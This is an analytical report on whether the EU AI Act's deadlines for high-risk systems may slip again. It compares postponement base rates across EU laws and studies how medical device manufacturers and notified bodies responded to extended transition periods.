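The dispute over Annex I that held up the Omnibus is unresolved for medical devices. For products under the laws in Section A of the annex, such as toys and medical devices, the AI Act's requirements apply directly and become part of the product's normal assessment. For products under the laws in Section B, such as aircraft, only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and matching AI requirements are supposed to be added to the product's own rules later.

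The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B and ordered the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and quality management, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own. Machine makers would therefore face similar requirements from the same date under a different law. But if the Commission writes the new rules late, there will be nothing to apply until they are finished.

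The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR and IVDR would move both laws to Section B. The Council of the European Union reported in June 2026 that several member states supported the aim of a single framework for medical devices with AI. Some of them also wanted to extend the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for these devices.

Supporters argue that manufacturers would otherwise have to prove similar things twice. In the preamble to the Omnibus, however, the European Parliament and Council say that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. The disagreement is about how much the MDR already covers. The MDR requires clinical evidence, which should expose an algorithm that performs badly overall, but it has no detailed counterpart to the AI Act's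 rules on training data. A skin cancer detector could do well on average and still fail on darker skin. A move to Section B would be safe only if the new medical device rules filled that gap.

In the Omnibus, legislators left medical devices in Section A and added a compromise that covers every law listed there. Where a product law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit the matching AI Act duties, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Council of the European Union had included this idea in its compromise text of May 2026. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, extendable to six, so the rules might not take effect until February 2028, half a year before the duties they are meant to reduce start to apply.

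A manufacturer of AI medical devices therefore does not know which requirements it will face in August 2028. If the MDR revision passes in 2027, as the UK government expects, and keeps the move to Section B, most of the direct AI Act duties will disappear. Notified bodies would then no longer need an AI Act designation to assess these devices, which would remove much of the certification bottleneck. If the revision stalls, the Commission's limits may still reduce the duties. If both the revision and the limits are late, all the duties will apply.

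Moving medical devices to Section B would also make a formal postponement less likely, because the sector with the best-documented shortage of certifiers would have less reason to ask for one. The 2 August 2028 date would still apply to the nine other product laws in Section A.

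## How often other regulatory dates slip

Legislators have postponed dates in both medical device laws and in the AI Act, but these three laws don't show how common postponement is in the EU. The EU has moved the dates of four of eleven other major laws. Of the laws it had already postponed once, as it has the AI Act, it postponed between 29% and 80% again, depending on how one counts.

### Eleven laws and their dates

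The rule for choosing past cases has to be set before looking at their outcomes, because a forecaster who chooses afterwards can get almost any figure. The table covers prominent digital, product-safety and sustainability laws that the EU has adopted since 2016 and that gave companies at least a year between adoption and the start of their main duties. This excludes the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest online platforms, because it applied less than eight months after adoption. A law counts as moved if the EU later changed the start date for any large group of companies. The first count leaves out the MDR, the IVDR and the AI Act so that the other laws can serve as an independent comparison.

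| Law | First date | Current date | Slippage (months) | Moves | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 | Held | 0 | 0 | |
| Digital Services Act (online platforms) | 17 Feb 2024 | Held | 0 | 0 | |
| MiCA (crypto-assets) | 30 June and 30 Dec 2024 | Held | 0 | 0 | |
| DORA (IT security in finance) | 17 Jan 2025 | Held | 0 | 0 | |
| Data Act (data from connected products) | 12 Sept 2025 | Held | 0 | 0 | |
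| Cybersecurity rules for radio equipment | 1 Aug 2024 | 1 Aug 2025 | 12 | 1 | Standards not ready |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 Jan 2027 | Unchanged, not yet due | 0 | 0 | |
| Cyber Resilience Act (security of digital products) | 11 Sept 2026 for reporting, 11 Dec 2027 for the rest | First date held, second not yet due | 0 | 0 | |
| Deforestation Regulation | 30 Dec 2024 | 30 Dec 2026 | 24 | 2 | Overloaded IT system, unprepared firms and countries |
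| Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, second wave | Reports in 2026 | Reports in 2028 | 24 | 1 | Simplification |
| Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive | 26 July 2027 | 26 July 2029 | 24 | 2 | Simplification |

The EU postponed 4 of the 11 laws, a base rate of 36%. The rate could still rise, because the Machinery Regulation and most of the Cyber Resilience Act are not yet due. If the EU postponed both, the rate would be 6 of 11, or 55%. Excluding both gives 4 of 9, or 44%, but this figure is slightly biased because the due diligence directive is not yet due either and would stay in the count only because its date has moved.

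When the EU did move a date in this group, each amendment added either one year or two.

### Why the four dates moved

The radio equipment rules protect connected devices such as baby monitors and smartwatches from hacking. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC for the supporting standards by 30 September 2023. In July 2023 it postponed the rules by a year. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) describes the matters the standards had to address as "very complex". The Commission could postpone the rules through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas moving the AI Act's dates takes a full legislative procedure.

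Smith explains that until the radio standards were ready, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body instead of assessing their own products. Providers of biometric AI are in much the same position now. The radio standards arrived in 2025, and the radio rules started on the new date.

The Deforestation Regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood. Companies may sell these goods in the EU only if they were produced legally and without deforestation, and a statement saying so is in an EU database. In December 2024 legislators gave large and medium companies another year to comply, until 30 December 2025, as Lewis Silkin's *Deforestation Regulation officially postponed again* (2025) recounts. A year later they postponed the deadline by another year. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650*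 (2025) attributes the second delay to new projections of much more database traffic than expected, and to the time that companies, member states and exporting countries needed to prepare. As with EUDAMED, part of the problem was a computer system that the Commission had to build.

Both deforestation amendments appeared in the Official Journal on 23 December, seven days before the deadline they replaced. The AI Omnibus left nine days. A third delay to the deforestation law now looks unlikely. The European Commission declined to propose more changes to the basic legal text in its *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026), published in May. In September, Condon's *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (2026) reported that a briefing for Australian exporters seemed to have removed any doubt about the start date. But the law will be much lighter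 than the version adopted in 2023. The Commission estimates that simplification has cut companies' yearly compliance costs by about 75%.

The EU postponed the two sustainability directives mainly because it had decided to rewrite them, rather than because standards or certifiers were missing. It did not want companies to prepare for duties it might soon drop. One directive makes companies report on their environmental and social impact, and the other makes them look for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains.

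It therefore passed a "stop-the-clock" directive, which came into force on 17 April 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Publication in the OJEU of the ‘Stop the clock’ Directive*. By then, companies in the second reporting wave were more than three months into the first year they would have had to report on. Eubelius' *Omnibus I Package* (2025) notes that the first wave, large public-interest companies with more than 500 employees, still had to report in 2025 despite the delay.

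The rewrite followed in February 2026 and postponed the due diligence duties by another year, to July 2029, according to EUbusiness' *EU to reduce sustainability reporting requirements for companies*. It also permanently exempted many companies. Under the first delay, the duties would have started with companies that had more than 3,000 employees and €900 million in turnover. The thresholds for EU companies are now 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*.

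Apart from the radio rules, every move in the table dates from December 2024 or later. The EU prioritised simpler rules and competitiveness in that period, and the preamble to the second deforestation delay cites a 2024 report on European competitiveness. When the Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act, an officer of the campaign group Finance Watch described the strategy to Euronews (2025) as "deregulate to accelerate". Several of the delays therefore share a political cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated delays.

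Some EU laws started on time in the same political climate. DORA and the Data Act did so in 2025, although financial regulators' detailed rules on subcontracting under DORA appeared months later. The Cyber Resilience Act's first duties also began on schedule. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Manufacturers don't need a certificate to report a flaw, and the MDR and AI Act duties that require no certificate have also mostly kept their dates.

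### Famous delays and forgotten successes

Law firms and trade associations write about postponements, but few people write about laws that take effect on time, so any list of well-known cases is likely to overrepresent delays.

A search for delays quickly finds two more. Battery makers were due to start checking their supplies of cobalt, graphite, lithium and nickel on 18 August 2025. On 21 May 2025, less than three months before that date, the Commission proposed a two-year delay. In the amending law, the European Union wrote that manufacturers needed time to adjust their supply chains and that designating notified bodies was "taking longer than expected". PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Simplification* adds that there was no settled standard for accrediting these bodies. The medical device laws had the same bottleneck, so it is not limited to industries that supply hospitals.

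In the other case, on chemical labels, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) changed dates that legislators had set 13 months earlier. The Commission had proposed replacing start dates in July 2026 and January 2027 with 1 January 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Dates of application and transitional provisions for chemical products (Omnibus VI)*.

Laws that started on time are harder to find than delayed ones. On 9 March 2016 the EU adopted new regulations on protective equipment such as respirators, on gas appliances and on cable cars. All three use notified bodies and harmonised standards, and they applied on 21 April 2018 as planned. They made fairly modest changes to older directives, so most of the standards and certifiers they needed already existed. The General Product Safety Regulation also applied on schedule, in December 2024.

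The next table shows how the base rate changes as these cases are added. The last column adds one imaginary law whose date moved and one whose date did not, so the share becomes (moved + 1) ÷ (laws + 2). This correction, Laplace's rule of succession, prevents a class of three laws from producing a forecast of 0% or 100%.

| Class | Moved | Share | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All laws** | | | |
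| The eleven laws above | 4 of 11 | 36% | 38% |
| With the MDR, IVDR and AI Act | 7 of 14 | 50% | 50% |
| With batteries and chemical labels as well | 9 of 16 | 56% | 56% |
| With the four punctual product laws as well | 9 of 20 | 45% | 45% |
| **By subject, from the eleven** | | | |
| Digital and financial services | 0 of 5 | 0% | 14% |
| Products | 1 of 3 | 33% | 40% |
| Sustainability | 3 of 3 | 100% | 80% |
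| **Laws that need certifiers or new technical standards** | | | |
| Radio equipment, machinery, Cyber Resilience Act, batteries | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| With the MDR, IVDR and AI Act | 5 of 7 | 71% | 67% |
| With the three punctual laws from 2016 as well | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| **Laws already postponed once, and then again** | | | |
| All eight, without the AI Act | 4 of 8 | 50% | 50% |
| Only those whose second date has moved or arrived | 4 of 5 | 80% | 71% |
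| Counting only application dates | 2 of 7 | 29% | 33% |

Laws that need certifiers or standards have the highest share of delays when the group includes the MDR, the IVDR and the AI Act, but those three cases prompted the comparison. Adding the three forgotten laws from 2016 brings the share back to 50%. It is also debatable which laws belong in the group. Sustainability reports follow EU reporting standards and need an auditor's check, while DORA and MiCA rely on technical rules from financial regulators. Adding these three laws to the original seven gives a share of 6 in 10.

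The laws in the last group most resemble the AI Act as it is now. Legislators postponed the deforestation and due diligence rules a second time, and they twice extended transition periods under both medical device laws. The radio equipment rules kept their second date. The second dates for sustainability reporting, batteries and chemical labels are still to come. If only application dates count, neither medical device law was delayed a second time, because the MDR's application date moved only once and the IVDR's never moved. The AI Act's dates are application dates, which is a reason to take the 29% figure seriously.

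All these figures are very uncertain. If the eleven laws were a random sample, a standard 95% interval for the true rate, based on 4 of 11, would run from 11% to 69%. The real uncertainty is larger because the laws are not a random sample and several of the delays have a common cause.

### The reference class problem

The AI Act is a digital law, a product law and a law that legislators have already postponed, and each description gives a different base rate of delay. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which arises whenever one can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification (Hájek, *The reference class problem is your problem too*).

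The reference class problem is most obvious for frequentists, who define a probability as the share of cases in which something happens. That share depends on which group of cases is counted, and the AI Act belongs to many groups. Hájek argues that the main rival theories have their own versions of the problem, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of confidence. A lawyer who instinctively puts the chance of another delay at 40% still faces the problem, because the instinct comes from some set of remembered cases, perhaps the MDR and little else.

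Hájek answers that probabilities are always conditional. We can state the chance that the AI Act's date will move given that it is an EU law, or given that it is an EU law already postponed once, but there is no single unconditional chance. This resolves the theoretical puzzle, but Hájek concedes that the practical one remains. A company deciding whether to hire compliance staff still has to choose which condition to rely on.

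Forecasters are often advised to use the narrowest reference class that has good data. For the AI Act, that might be EU product laws that need certifiers or new standards and that the EU has already postponed once. The four such laws cover radio equipment, batteries, medical devices (the MDR) and in vitro diagnostics (the IVDR). The EU has postponed the MDR and IVDR again, but not the other two. However, the MDR and IVDR risked removing products already in use, which the AI Act mostly does not. Excluding them for that reason is sensible, but it lowers the base rate of a further delay from 50% to 0% and leaves too few laws for the rate to mean much.

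*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that choosing a reference class is easier when there are many predictions to make. An insurer with a million drivers can test whether age or type of car predicts accidents better, and can correct a classification that keeps failing. Nobody can do this for a single law with two dates. The best substitute is to calculate the rate of delay for several reasonable classes and treat the spread between them as part of the uncertainty. Classes that reflect a cause of delay deserve more weight than those based on a label such as "digital".

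### Colorado and South Korea

AI laws outside the EU are another possible reference class. They cover the same technology and some of the same companies, but they do not depend on EU standards or notified bodies.

In 2024, Colorado passed a law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing and health care. It was due to take effect in February 2026, and Governor Jared Polis, who signed it with reservations, asked legislators to revisit it before then. In 2025 they failed to agree on changes and only moved the date to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). On 14 May 2026, 47 days before the new date, Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

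Colorado's AI law was delayed by 11 months in total, but the cuts to its requirements are more important. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* lists risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews among the original requirements, and says the new law eliminates many of them. The remaining requirements are mainly notices, records and a right to human review.

Enforcement may not begin even on the January date. The AI company xAI has challenged the law, and LawFuel reports that a court has suspended enforcement of both the old and the new version. The suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI does not have to file until the state has finished its detailed rules.

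South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament approved in December 2024, took effect as planned on 22 January 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). But the government promised companies at least a year without investigations or fines, according to *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026). The US government's International Trade Administration notes that the promise does not cover exceptional cases.

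Legislators thus moved one of the two dates, or two of three if the EU's AI Act is included. So few cases are almost no help in estimating how often dates slip, but they are more useful for showing what forms a delay can take. A forecaster who looks only at start dates would count South Korea as a full success, although companies there have faced little risk of a fine so far. The EU could do something similar in December 2027, without an amendment, by asking national authorities to be lenient with companies in the first year.

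When the EU delayed its deforestation rules and due diligence directive a second time, it also cut the duties they impose, and Colorado did the same with its law. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that a second postponement of the AI Act would probably be part of another rewrite.

### How much weight the medical device record deserves

The MDR is usually chosen as a guide to the AI Act because the two share legal mechanisms and lawmakers, but these features cannot explain why some laws were late, because laws that started on time had them too. The same institutions passed the GDPR and the Data Act, which both started on time, and the protective equipment rules used the same legal mechanisms. The lawmakers do overlap, since the current Parliament sits from 2024 until 2029 and most of the members who voted on the AI Omnibus would also vote on another delay before August 2028.

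The MDR is more informative because it has two features that only some of these laws share. Companies depended on preparation by others that was late, and they could not sell their products without it. The radio equipment and deforestation rules had both features, and the EU postponed both laws. Companies unprepared for the GDPR risked a fine but could usually keep trading. Companies did need a certificate under the protective equipment rules, but certifiers were available.

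The AI Act's high-risk duties have the first feature, but they have the second only for some systems because the others allow self-assessment. This makes another delay to the December 2027 date less likely, but has much less effect on the August 2028 date, when the duties for AI in medical devices begin.

Critics of the comparison point to three other differences. The strongest is that the AI Act exempts most existing systems, whereas the MDR threatened products already in use. This should make legislators less willing to postpone, but it probably lowers the chance of a delay by less than it first seems. The exemption was already in the law when they postponed it in July 2026. It also means they cannot relieve the pressure by giving existing products more time, as they did for diagnostic tests.

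The pandemic is a weaker objection because it mainly explains the single delay to the MDR's application date. There were also too few notified bodies for the battery rules, and the pandemic did not cause that shortage. Excluding the COVID-19 delay lowers the estimate for application dates a little and hardly affects the evidence on notified bodies.

The third difference is that the old directives still applied to medical devices during each delay, whereas no equivalent rules cover AI while the AI Act is postponed. In principle, this makes delay more harmful to the public and so less attractive to legislators. But it did not stop the Omnibus, and AI companies and several governments have pressed for lighter rules much harder than anyone defended the old date.

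Other differences make the AI Act's dates more likely to slip than the MDR's. AI providers lack the older international standards that device makers could fall back on. The EU's drive for simplification, which began after it first postponed the MDR, has also given legislators a reason to reopen laws even when preparation is on schedule.

On balance, the MDR is a good guide for AI in medical devices but a poor one for recruitment or credit software. The radio equipment rules are a closer match for Annex III, especially for biometric systems, because the main obstacle was a set of new standards that would let companies avoid a notified body. The date for those rules slipped once, by 12 months, and then held. But the standards were ready by the second date, and most of the AI Act's standards may not be.

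The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is one of two laws that will soon add to the evidence. A year before that date, manufacturers asked the Commission to postpone the regulation's cybersecurity requirements because the standards were not expected until late 2026, according to CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026). Industry associations also wanted at least two more years before certain AI systems in machines needed an independent assessment. The trade union confederation ETUC opposed both requests. In the autumn of 2026, the Swedish research institute RISE still gave the January date in its *Webinar* (2026). If that date holds, the EU will have started applying another product law with standards barely finished, as it did with the MDR in 2021.

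The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's Annex III duties. Both sets of duties depend on new standards, and many software companies will have to meet both deadlines. A proposal to postpone one would give legislators an easy opportunity to postpone the other.

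## What firms did when the dates moved

Delaying a law helps only if companies use the time to prepare. Manufacturers had to file an application to get extra time under the 2023 extension of the MDR's transition period, and they filed thousands. Many then held back the documents that notified bodies needed to start work. By 2025, notified bodies were laying off staff, three years after a shortage of notified bodies had threatened the transition.

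### The rush to apply

Regulation 2023/607 gave manufacturers of legacy devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, but only if they applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and signed an agreement with one by 26 September 2024. Casus Consulting warned companies that they would have to take their devices off the market if they missed these steps.

The table shows how the running totals changed in each four-month period, based on the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Survey results of the 20th NB survey* (2026). A few notified bodies cannot sort all their applications by type of certification procedure, so the third column leaves out the unsorted ones.

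| Period | All applications | Applications sorted by procedure | Agreements signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to February 2024 | +2,578 | +2,254 | +1,271 |
| February to June 2024 | +5,563 | +5,176 | +3,039 |
| June to October 2024 | +2,050 | +2,129 | +2,366 |
| October 2024 to February 2025 | +452 | +1,772 | +747 |
| February to June 2025 | +4,431 | +1,805 | +979 |
| June to October 2025 | +187 | +2,592 | +1,971 |
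| October 2025 to February 2026 | −209 | −209 | −728 |

Applications more than doubled in the period that included the May 2024 deadline. Manufacturers filed about 3,000 more than they would have at the previous pace, and applications then fell back. Days before the deadline, Sabina Hoekstra-van den Bosch of the German certifier TÜV SÜD described a "catch up effect", according to Al-Faruque's *Notified bodies concerned with lack of MDR/IVDR applications as deadlines approach* (2024). The September deadline had a similar effect on agreements. Companies signed 1,334 in September and October 2024 and 444 in the next two months.

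The rise of 4,431 applications in early 2025 is probably a counting effect rather than a second rush, since no MDR application deadline fell in those months. Unsorted applications account for 2,626 of the increase, after falling by 1,320 in the previous period. Sorted applications rose by about 1,800 in each period, and the institute's separate two-monthly count rose by only 845 between February and June 2025. Several notified bodies also changed how they count, which explains why some running totals fell.

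After that, manufacturers may have filed very few applications for products that were not yet certified. Between June 2025 and February 2026, applications to change existing certificates rose by 3,481, while the two-monthly count of all applications rose by only 2,463. Changes in how applications were counted may distort these figures too.

The figures for diagnostic tests are weaker evidence than the 2024 device figures, for which all the counts agree. Under the 2024 extension, makers of existing class D tests had to apply by 26 May 2025. Total IVDR applications rose by 195 in the four months to February 2025, by 688 between February and June, and by 221 in the next four months. But the two-monthly count shows rises of 191, 479 and 520 over the same periods, with no drop after the deadline.

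### Held-back files and idle assessors

Manufacturers could secure the extension by applying, but a notified body can't assess a device until it has the technical file, which documents the device's design, testing and clinical evidence. In November 2024, Graeme Tunbridge of the British certifier BSI said manufacturers were signing agreements but delaying these files "until much closer to the new deadlines" (Al-Faruque, *Experts*, 2024). TÜV SÜD was also receiving fewer files than it had planned for.

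RAPS's *Team-NB asks for regulatory clarity* (2023) reports that by August 2023, five months after the extension, the notified bodies' association Team-NB saw less urgency among manufacturers, even though its members had capacity to spare. Team-NB (2023) warned in its position paper that the extension alone would not ensure a successful transition. The MDCG, which brings together the national device authorities, also called on manufacturers to apply without further delay.

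Requests to submit files late became more widespread while the deadlines were still far away. In June 2025, 44 of 50 notified bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that manufacturers were asking to submit files later than agreed, and 14 said this affected more than half of their files. In the institute's next count, in December, 48 of 52 bodies reported such requests, and 20 said they affected more than half of their files. Requests to postpone factory audits were less common, but 31 bodies had received them.

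Gert Bos, head of the consultancy Qserve, told a conference in March 2025 that notified bodies were "screaming for work" and that one had cut 10% of its staff. Eglovitch's *EU device expert warns manufacturers not to wait until the last minute* (2025) also cites an estimate that manufacturers had prepared but not submitted 70 to 80% of their files. The basis for that estimate is unclear, and Qserve sells help with such files.

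Staff numbers are firmer evidence. Team-NB (2026) reports that its members' own assessment staff fell by 8% in 2025, from 3,631 full-time equivalents to 3,358, even though the survey covered two more members. Subcontractors fell by 21%. Team-NB blames suspended applications and expects little new work until legislators vote on the MDR's revision. It has an interest in encouraging manufacturers to submit files, but its members are unlikely to have dismissed trained assessors for that purpose.

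Team-NB concludes that notified bodies had "more than enough resources to meet market needs". That was true in 2025, but clearly false in 2022 and may be false again in late 2027. The transition period for class III devices ends on 31 December 2027. Training an assessor takes 12 to 18 months, so one hired in December 2026 would be ready between December 2027 and June 2028. The extension gave notified bodies time to build capacity. Manufacturers left some of that capacity unused, and notified bodies have now cut it shortly before they are likely to need it.

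### Incomplete files and lost time

The rush to apply also seems to have lowered the quality of submissions. In October 2023, 13 of 39 notified bodies said fewer than a quarter of the submissions they received were complete. In June 2024, just after the application deadline, 23 of 49 said so, and by February 2026 this had fallen to 15 of 52. Team-NB's survey shows a similar improvement for medical devices, but 65% of files still lack at least half the required information. For diagnostic tests, 42% lack three-quarters of it.

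Notified bodies' reasons for refusing applications changed as capacity grew. In October 2022, a lack of resources accounted for 26% of the reasons given, almost the same share as applications outside the body's designation. By February 2026 it had fallen to 6%, and incomplete applications were far more common. In a separate survey of companies for the Commission's evaluation, published by the Council of the European Union, 55% of refusals were because the device was outside the notified body's designation and 16% because the application was incomplete. Manufacturers could have avoided many of these refusals by checking what a notified body covers before applying.

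Notified bodies estimate that a file spends 44% of the certification time with them and 56% with the manufacturer. If certification takes 16 months, the notified body spends about seven months checking the file, and the manufacturer spends about nine revising documents and answering questions. For diagnostics, the manufacturer's share is 61%, according to GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*.

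These are rough estimates from one side of the process, and individual notified bodies put their own share between 20% and 90%. Notified bodies also caused delays. In July 2023, Bos said that some companies were waiting 12 to 18 months for feedback on their answers to earlier questions, according to Al-Faruque's *MDR/IVDR survey shows NBs have increased capacity* (2023). But by 2025, manufacturers could save more time by submitting complete files than by waiting for more notified bodies.

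### What manufacturers said about their plans

Manufacturers describe the same period mainly in terms of cost. *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026), a position paper from the trade association MedTech Europe, states that more than 70% of manufacturers had to put extra resources into compliance and that one in three now gives the EU lower priority for first approvals. About 60% call administrative burden and approval costs the main barrier to launching innovative devices in the EU. MedTech Europe gave no sample sizes for these percentages and used them to argue for lighter rules. Companies with complaints are also more likely to answer such a survey.

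Weltzentrum der Medizintechnik's *European survey confirms worrying development* summarises an industry survey taken when more than 85% of over 500,000 existing products still had no MDR certificate. More than half of the respondents planned to reduce their range, and in those companies about a third of products were at risk. Between 15% and 30% of small and medium-sized companies had no access to a notified body designated under the MDR. These answers probably overstate the problem, since companies hoping for an extension had a reason to sound pessimistic.

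A study whose sponsor had less stake in the result supports the same conclusion. The consultancy EY found for the European Commission that more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges, according to Eglovitch's *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026). The complaints about cost were therefore more than lobbying, although this figure does not distinguish companies that dropped a single product from those that dropped half their range.

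Some companies may have wanted the extra time for products they never intended to certify. A manufacturer planning to retire a device in 2024 could apply for a certificate, sell the device until 2027 or 2028 and then withdraw the application. Nobody can count these cases from the published totals, which don't separate such applications from serious ones.

Data on completed transfers are also poor. In October 2024, 14 notified bodies reported that fewer than a quarter of their clients had moved all the devices they intended to move to the MDR. By June 2025, 22 bodies reported this. The share of clients who had finished can't have fallen that much in eight months, so the bodies were probably guessing or had changed how they counted.

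### Why companies wait

Bos summed up the incentive in a question: "Why would you rush your dossier through the notified bodies?" A simple model gives an answer. A company can prepare now or wait. If it waits and the date moves, it saves an amount S because it spends the money later. If it waits and the date holds, it loses an amount L in sales and rush fees. With p as the chance that the date moves, waiting pays when

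p × S > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L ÷ (S + L)

Suppose compliance costs a company €1 million. At 5% interest, spending it 43 months early, the length of the delay for class III devices, costs about €190,000, so S, the saving from waiting if the deadline moves, is roughly €200,000. If missing the deadline would cost the company €600,000, it should wait only if it thinks the chance of delay is above 75%. If the delay is also likely to bring lighter rules that save another €400,000, S rises to €600,000 and the threshold falls to 50%. This would explain why manufacturers held back files while the MDR's revision was pending.

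The model becomes more interesting when waiting affects the date itself. Lawmakers extended the MDR's transition period partly because manufacturers were unprepared, so each company that waits makes a delay a little more likely. Suppose that S is €200,000 for every company, while L is spread evenly between zero and €800,000. If companies expect a 50% chance of delay, a quarter of them wait. At 70%, 58% wait, and at 80% they all do. Suppose also that the chance of delay is 30% if every company is ready and 90% if none is:

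chance of delay = 30% + 60% × share of companies that wait

If companies initially expect a 70% chance of delay, 58% of them wait and the true chance is 65%. As they correct their expectations, fewer wait, and the chance settles at 40%, with one company in six waiting. But if they initially expect a 78% chance, then 89% wait and the true chance is 83%. Soon everyone waits, and the chance is 90%. The tipping point is an initial expectation of 75%. The same law could therefore have a 40% or a 90% chance of delay depending only on what companies believed at the start, and each past extension gives them a reason to expect another.

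Conditions on the extension can break this cycle. Suppose companies know in advance that they will get extra time only if they have done part of the work by the original date. A company that does nothing then misses the deadline even if the date moves for others, so every company does at least the required part and can save money only by delaying the rest.

| Share of the work required by the original date | S | Chance of delay if expectations start low | Tipping point |
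|---|---|---|---|
| None | €200,000 | 40% | 75% |
| A quarter | €150,000 | 36% | 82% |
| Half | €100,000 | 34% | 89% |
| Three-quarters | €50,000 | 32% | None |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A light condition helps a little, but a demanding one removes the risk that everyone waits because everyone else does. Regulation 2023/607 was closer to a light condition, since it required an application, an agreement and a quality management system but let companies postpone much of the product file, and many did.

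The condition for the extension was also weak because lawmakers published it in March 2023, 14 months before the application deadline. A manufacturer that had done nothing before March could still qualify. The condition got companies to apply after the extension, but it did not reward those that had prepared earlier. Manufacturers that remember this may expect the next extension to give them another chance to catch up.

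The model leaves out other reasons for waiting. Bos said that companies gave priority to other regulatory work, and he admitted in late 2024 that the reasons for the lack of submissions were "not always clear". If most files were ready, manufacturers had already paid for much of the preparation, so saving that money can't explain why they delayed submitting them. They may have wanted to postpone the notified body's fees and follow-up questions. The five-year limit on MDR certificates gave them another reason to wait, because a certificate issued earlier also expires earlier.

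### The cost of preparing early

A company that met the original timetable paid for compliance years before competitors that waited. Suppose one manufacturer certified a lower-risk device in May 2024 and a rival waits until December 2028. The first must renew its certificate by May 2029, so it is already preparing for its second certification when the rival completes its first. The rival doesn't have to renew until December 2033. The December 2025 proposal would remove the fixed expiry date for most certificates, which would spare both early and late companies the renewal.

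There seem to be no reliable figures on how much early preparation cost device makers, but it did bring them benefits. A legacy device loses its protection if its design changes significantly, so a company with an MDR certificate can improve its product more freely, subject to its notified body's approval. It also avoids the queue that notified bodies expect in 2027 and 2028. These advantages are greatest for products that change quickly, such as software, and small for products that rarely change, such as surgical clamps.

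Notified bodies also prepared early, and their losses are easier to see. In 2023 they increased their assessment staff and subcontractors by about 10% and their administrative staff by 22%. By May 2024, some assessors already lacked work because manufacturers had put applications on hold. Team-NB now warns that some bodies may close. Certifiers deciding whether to hire AI specialists for August 2028 face a similar risk, because a further delay would leave them paying people with nothing to assess.

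### Readiness for the AI Act

Evidence on how companies prepared for the AI Act is much thinner than the device data. The best from 2025 comes from Kilian and colleagues' interviews with 23 organisations, which are too few to show how common early preparation was.

Vision Compliance (2026), a regulatory advisory firm, reported on 1 April that 78% of organisations had not taken meaningful steps towards compliance. The original deadline was then four months away, but more than four months had passed since the Commission proposed moving it. The firm sells help with compliance and assessed only its own clients, who may have hired it because they were behind. The figure also doesn't separate companies that were betting on a delay from those that had not realised the law applied to them.

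Ethisphere (2026), which benchmarks corporate ethics programmes, surveyed 134 organisations in June and July 2026, as legislators were completing the Omnibus. It advised compliance departments to start measuring their own AI use immediately, because they could not reconstruct a 16-month record later. Comparing its survey with Vision Compliance's would not show whether the Omnibus changed behaviour, because the two used different groups of companies.

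Submissions are a better guide to what firms did than readiness surveys, but the data cover only medical devices. Team-NB's members received 86 MDR applications for devices with AI or machine learning in 2025, about half as many as the year before. Certificates for such devices rose by 40%, to 175, as notified bodies worked through earlier applications. Uncertainty about the AI Act may have contributed to the drop in applications, but manufacturers were holding back applications for other devices too.

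Companies, including banks, welcomed the extra time, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). Some will prepare anyway because their customers require it. In *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, Sharma argues that many non-EU suppliers will first face pressure from a customer's questionnaire, which can arrive regardless of the legal date. A supplier that could lose a contract over a questionnaire has a reason to prepare even if it is sure the date will move. Customer pressure is less help to job applicants or borrowers, who don't choose the software that assesses them.

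The AI Omnibus appears to set no condition for companies like the one in Regulation 2023/607. A company that had done nothing by July 2026 got the same extra 16 or 12 months as one that was nearly ready. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* describes the trigger in the Commission's original proposal, which depended on public preparation. The closest equivalent in the final law applies to certifiers. Existing notified bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028 if they want to keep assessing AI in the products they certify.

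The exemption for existing systems gives firms a further incentive to launch early without complying. For example, a provider of recruitment software can launch sooner and put off compliance. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption and the delay together "a loophole", according to Agent Liability EU (2026).

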